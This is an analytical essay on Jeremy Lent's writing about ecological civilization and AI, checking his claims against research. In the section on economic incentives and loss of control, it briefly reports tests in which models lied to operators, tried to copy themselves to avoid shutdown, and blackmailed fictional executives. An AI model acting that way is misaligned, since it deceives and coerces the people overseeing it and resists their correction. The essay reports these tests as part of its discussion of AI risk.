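Lent responds to the charge of naivety by saying it is more naive to expect small improvements to rescue a system heading for disaster. He recommends "backcasting", which means deciding what a lasting civilization would need and then working backwards to steps people can take now. He does not expect quick results. When he discussed a global citizens' assembly on the podcast Accidental Gods, he said that something would have to "unravel" first, and that he was not predicting it within five or ten years.

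"Toward an Ecocivilization" appeared on the Great Transition Campaign's forum, where other coalition members responded. Sandra Waddock welcomed it and urged the others to adopt Lent's framing if they found it good enough to act on, rather than hold out for full agreement.

Michael Lewis had no objection to the vision either, but thought that Lent had skipped an earlier question. His reply, which Resilience republished as *An exchange on Jeremy Lent’s essay 'Toward an Ecocivilization'* (2026), starts from the planetary boundaries, nine limits that scientists have proposed for a safe and stable Earth, covering such things as greenhouse gases and ocean acidity. Humanity has crossed seven of them. Lewis argued that for two centuries cheap fossil energy made it reasonable to assume that human ingenuity would stay ahead of the problems it created, but that the same energy helped push the planet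 out of the stable conditions in which civilization developed. He concluded that people need to reconsider their priorities, and how much they can still control, before they choose a strategy.

Lent uses the same figure for a different purpose, telling Feltman that crossing seven boundaries shows why small reforms are unrealistic and why people should start from the future they want. Lewis's argument raises a difficulty for that method, because a future planned on the assumption of a stable climate may no longer be possible. How serious this is depends on how much damage people can still reverse. Crossing a boundary means that the risk of severe change is rising, but it does not make that change inevitable.

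Lent does not appear to have published a reply to Lewis. In 2019 he had faced a more pessimistic version of the argument in Jem Bendell's "Deep Adaptation," which called on people to prepare for societal collapse. Lent responded with an essay proposing "Deep Transformation," and Bendell answered him the next day, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. Shortly before *Ecocivilization* came out, Lent wrote that each climate disaster was bringing the current system closer to collapse, and that this created an obligation to offer future generations a direction.

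## Organisations, essays and his views on AI

Lent has founded or co-founded three organisations to develop that direction. The oldest is the nonprofit Liology Institute, which he was already running by 2017. It promotes liology, his blend of systems science and older traditions. The name means roughly the study of *li*, or organising patterns. According to an author biography, the institute held regular workshops and other events in the San Francisco Bay Area. It seems to have depended heavily on Lent. The *Liology Institute* page on the website of MAHB, a Stanford-hosted environmental network, lists him as the contact and only member, although it would not have counted people who simply came to workshops.

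He later founded the Deep Transformation Network, an online community for people interested in how to reach an ecological civilization. It shares its name with his 2019 reply to Bendell. He also co-founded the Ecocivilization Coalition. His biographies don't give membership figures for either group, so their reach is hard to judge.

Lent also has a blog, *Patterns of Meaning*, and a Substack newsletter, *Ecocivilization*. The website Resilience republished at least six of his essays between May and October 2026. He often gives talks, usually about ecological civilization, including an online lecture for ProSocial World's *Identifying the Principles of an Ecological Civilization* (2022). In a talk for the Cobb Institute's *Envisioning an Ecological Civilization in Theory and Practice*, he planned to start with the basic principles of life and work up through ecosystems to human society.

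When he toured with *Ecocivilization* in 2026, people at every event asked about AI. He had avoided discussing it at length in the book because he expected anything he wrote to be out of date by publication. But he had been writing essays about it since 2017.

### The corporation as an AI

In November 2017 Stephen Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization. Lent replied later that month, in an essay carried by ZNetwork, that the corporation was an artificial intelligence already devouring the Earth. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. Lent argued that a corporation pursues returns for its investors in the same way, with no interest in human welfare. It cannot go to prison, it never has to die, and it can move its factories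 to wherever unions are weakest.

He also thought the well-meaning inventors of the corporation had made the same mistake that AI developers might. Seventeenth-century charters limited investors' losses to the sum they had invested, to encourage people to fund risky voyages to Asia. But investors who can gain more than they can lose have a reason to be reckless, and frauds and a crash followed.

Some of the essay's evidence is poor, although its comparison with AI does not depend on it. Lent quotes Abraham Lincoln as lamenting that "corporations have been enthroned", but historians regard the quotation as a forgery. He also says that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations, but that figure comes from comparing companies' sales with governments' revenue, which is much smaller than a country's whole economy.

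Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had made the same argument in 2013. Boucher, who collected several versions on his blog, mentions the science fiction novelist Charles Stross's description of corporations as slow-motion AIs. He also quotes a 2017 essay by Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, who thought Silicon Valley capitalists had imagined "a devil in their own image". The education writer Stephen Downes reported that the blogger Ton Zijlstra liked Lent's version because it directs ethical questions about AI at organisations that already exist.

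In "Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?" (2018), Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to the comparison. He agreed that corporations can do things no individual can, and that their goals may conflict with other people's. But their ideas still come from human beings. Hiring a thousand more engineers improves the odds that one of them will have a brilliant idea, but a superintelligent machine might have ideas that no human could think of.

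Corporations also need people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press. Governments can shut corporations down, as Lent knew from NextCard. An AI that had escaped human control might not have these weaknesses. The comparison is a good way to explain how a badly chosen goal can do harm without anyone intending it, but it does not support Lent's claim that people worried about AI are "looking in the wrong place". If societies have struggled to control something as slow as a corporation, they have more reason to worry about AI.

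In 2017, Lent's proposed remedies were worker-owned cooperatives and charters that required companies to serve people and the planet as well as profit. Shareholders would sue a company that broke its own standards. By 2026 he wanted panels chosen by lottery to enforce such standards instead, which makes more sense, since shareholders often profit when companies break them.

The AI industry has tried something close to the earlier version. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Both companies still compete hard to build more powerful models. This suggests Lent was right to look for a stronger check, although nobody knows how they would have behaved under ordinary charters.

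### Conceptual and animate intelligence

By June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, Lent accepted that AI itself was a threat to human existence. In *To Counter AI Risk, We Must Develop an Integrated Intelligence* (Resilience, 2023), he explained the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI's goals compatible with human welfare. A superintelligence might develop its own goals and destroy people as a side effect, much as humans are driving gorillas towards extinction without regarding them as enemies.

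Lent backed several proposals then in circulation for developers to label AI-generated material, publish the source code of new systems, and show that a new version was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. He wanted governments to restrict further increases in AI's power until somebody solved the alignment problem. Publishing the code would let outsiders inspect a system, but it would also help them build their own, which partly conflicts with that aim.

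Lent extended his distinction between conceptual and animate consciousness to intelligence. He thought AI researchers recognised only the conceptual kind, which IQ tests measure, and overlooked the animate kind, which he sees in all living things. Even a single cell takes in the molecules it needs, keeps others out and repairs itself. Lent calls the combination of the two kinds "integrated intelligence", and thinks compassion and wisdom depend on it. He compares it to the Chinese idea of *tiren*, which means knowing something with the whole body and mind.

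Lent says machine intelligence is "purely analytical". This is doubtful even on his own terms, because he associates animate intelligence with intuition and conceptual intelligence with deliberate analysis. A neural network recognises a face without following rules that anyone wrote down, which looks more like intuition. He also dismisses AI as "nothing other than a pattern recognition device", which is a strange criticism because he had written a book about pattern-finding as the drive that shaped human culture. His point that AI has no living body to look after is stronger. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence needs a body, but a machine could be dangerous without one.

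Before asking how to align AI with human flourishing, he says, people must ask what flourishing requires. His own answer draws on the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef's list of basic human needs, which includes affection, freedom and participation. Lent adds healthy ecosystems. AI researchers had paid more attention to the distinction between these two questions than he suggests. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had separated the technical question from the moral one in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). Some researchers also share Lent's complaint that the field concentrates on preventing harm and neglects flourishing.

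Even a good account of flourishing would not solve the technical problem. Developers who agreed on every human need would still have to build a system that reliably served those needs, and find out whether it actually did so or only appeared to. Lent does not suggest how. He wants humans to develop integrated intelligence, and they might then choose a less destructive economy. That would be a very slow response to a technology he described as advancing in "weeks and days".

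### Lent and the metacrisis

Lent also uses the term "metacrisis" in the 2023 essay. It refers to the idea that ecological, social and technological crises share underlying causes and must be understood together. He applies it to the combination of inequality, runaway technology, climate breakdown and ecological devastation, which he blames on the pursuit of shareholder value. He credits the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger with the view that AI speeds up the causes of all these problems.

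Nate Hagens, another writer in this circle, recalled on his podcast The Great Simplification that he had started from energy and money, while Schmachtenberger had started from existential risks, especially AI. Hagens thinks energy, money and technology have combined into a "superorganism". Much like Lent, he concludes that under the present system AI can at best be a more powerful tool for continuing the damage. Lent puts more weight than Hagens does on the beliefs behind the economy, and spends much more of his time describing what could replace it.

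Bendell is more pessimistic than Lent about society's prospects but more willing to see uses for AI now. In *After the alarm*, Bendell (2025) describes activists who use AI to analyse data on pollution, deforestation and corruption so they can choose targets or hold powerful people to account.

In 2026 Lent listed the same four troubles in the same order, but he explained them through the Windigo and no longer called them the metacrisis.

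### AI under Windigo's Law

In Resilience's *Our Civilization’s Disease Has a Name* (2026), Lent names what is wrong with modern civilization after the Windigo, a cannibalistic monster in Ojibwe tradition. He had discussed the monster in 2018 under its other name, Wetiko, in For The Wild's *Jeremy Lent on Depatterning Wetiko*. His "Windigo's Law" holds that capital will never stop exploiting new opportunities for greater returns.

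He applied the law to AI in the first part of a planned series, "AI and Ecocivilization", which appeared in his newsletter on 8 July 2026 and on Resilience that October. He argues that an entrepreneur with a good idea gets money only if investors expect a profit. If the product succeeds, the founders are pressed to earn as much from it as possible and stay ahead of their competitors. Lent accepts that AI may cure most diseases, but he thinks that under capitalism it will intensify extraction and move more wealth to a tiny elite.

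The mechanism is plausible, but "never" is too strong. Governments have closed off profitable opportunities before, as when they phased out chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, and Lent's own plan for corporate charters works only if they can do so again. Capital is also not the only force behind AI. Lent himself mentions geopolitical pressure, and governments would have military reasons to compete even if nobody made a profit.

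#### Efficiency and resource use

Lent does not expect AI to save the climate by making industry more efficient. He cites the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal. Lent says that efficiency gains "inevitably" lead to more exploitation, and that fifty years of research have confirmed this for almost every material improvement studied.

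Economists call the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If a new car uses 20% less fuel per mile and its owner drives 10% further because each mile is cheaper, fuel use still falls by 12%. It rises only if the owner drives over 25% further. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell found that for driving and home heating in rich countries, this direct rebound usually cancels less than 30% of the expected saving. Effects across the whole economy are larger and harder to measure. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they may cancel more than half of the expected saving.

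The evidence on materials supports Lent better. In a 2017 study, Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas examined 57 cases and found none in which technical progress had outpaced growing demand. But demand also grows as populations grow and people become richer, so rising use does not prove that efficiency caused the increase. The research justifies Lent's doubt that efficiency alone will reduce the world's consumption, but it does not show that efficiency always raises consumption.

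His example of fusion power is different, because fusion would replace fossil fuels rather than burn them more efficiently. Cheap fusion might well increase the world's total use of energy and materials while cutting carbon emissions.

#### Work

Lent fears a "techno-feudal" world in which a few people own the AI systems and everyone else loses the power to strike, because employers no longer need their labour. He argues that earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work while creating others, but that AI could replace office workers and, through robotics, manual workers at the same time.

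He says over a third of American workers already do gig work, which he describes as insecure and badly paid. Surveys produce totals that high by counting anyone who freelanced at all during the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts people's main jobs, classed 7.4% of workers as independent contractors in July 2023, and many of them were well-paid professionals.

In another essay on Resilience, from June 2026, Lent presented the concentration of wealth through AI as a further reason for a social dividend. But if AI weakens workers as much as he fears, they will also find it harder to win a dividend, so the reform may need to come before the disruption it is meant to soften.

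#### False news

Lent writes that false stories reach "six times as many people as true stories", and that platforms' algorithms therefore favour them. The number appears to come from Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral's "The Spread of True and False News Online" (2018), but there it refers to speed. They followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

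False stories also reached more people. The top 1% commonly spread to between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. However, the researchers attributed the difference mainly to what users chose to share, and did not test whether Twitter's algorithms promoted false stories over true ones. Their findings support Lent's general concern about false news better than his explanation of it. He expects AI to make the problem worse by producing convincing fake voices and videos, and by feeding people content that confirms their beliefs.

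#### Dependence on chatbots

Lent also takes up the philosopher Zak Stein's idea of "attachment hacking". Children need to form attachments to their parents and other people, and Stein thinks companies can exploit the same need by designing chatbots that seem to care about their users. Lent adds that humans readily imagine minds where there are none, as when they see faces in clouds. He thinks even people who consider themselves too sophisticated to be fooled are vulnerable.

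Lent repeats a claim by the Center for Humane Technology that therapy and companionship are the most popular use of AI. Records of actual use do not support this. In "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so that share came to more than 300 million a week. Lent is probably wrong about how typical this use is, but he has good reason to take it seriously.

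### Economic incentives and loss of control

Most of the harms in the 2026 essay would come from AI that did what its owners wanted. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking all night may be working as the company intended. The loss of control that some researchers worry about involves systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. A cooperative or a government could build such a system by accident, so changing who owns AI would not be enough to prevent this.

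Lent takes this danger seriously too. Near the end of the essay he mentions tests in which leading models lied to their operators, tried to copy themselves to avoid being shut down, and attempted to blackmail fictional executives. He also warns that AI-written code is speeding up AI development, and that competition is pushing companies and countries to use AI in high-stakes areas before testing it enough. His economic argument helps explain the technical risk, because a developer who fears losing a race has less time to find out what a model will do. But he gives loss of control much less space than he did in 2023.

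By early December 2026, Resilience had published only the first of the three planned articles. Lent has said the second will cover "unexpected opportunities" for people working towards positive change, and the third will discuss what it would mean to align AI with the flourishing of humans and other living things.

In 2023 Lent hoped that the threat of AI might unite humanity as an alien invasion would, and in 2026 he again suggested that its dangers could help bring about a fairer society. His own account of those dangers makes this harder to believe. An alien invasion might unite people because everyone could see it, but Lent expects AI to leave them in separate realities, "unable to reason together or act together".
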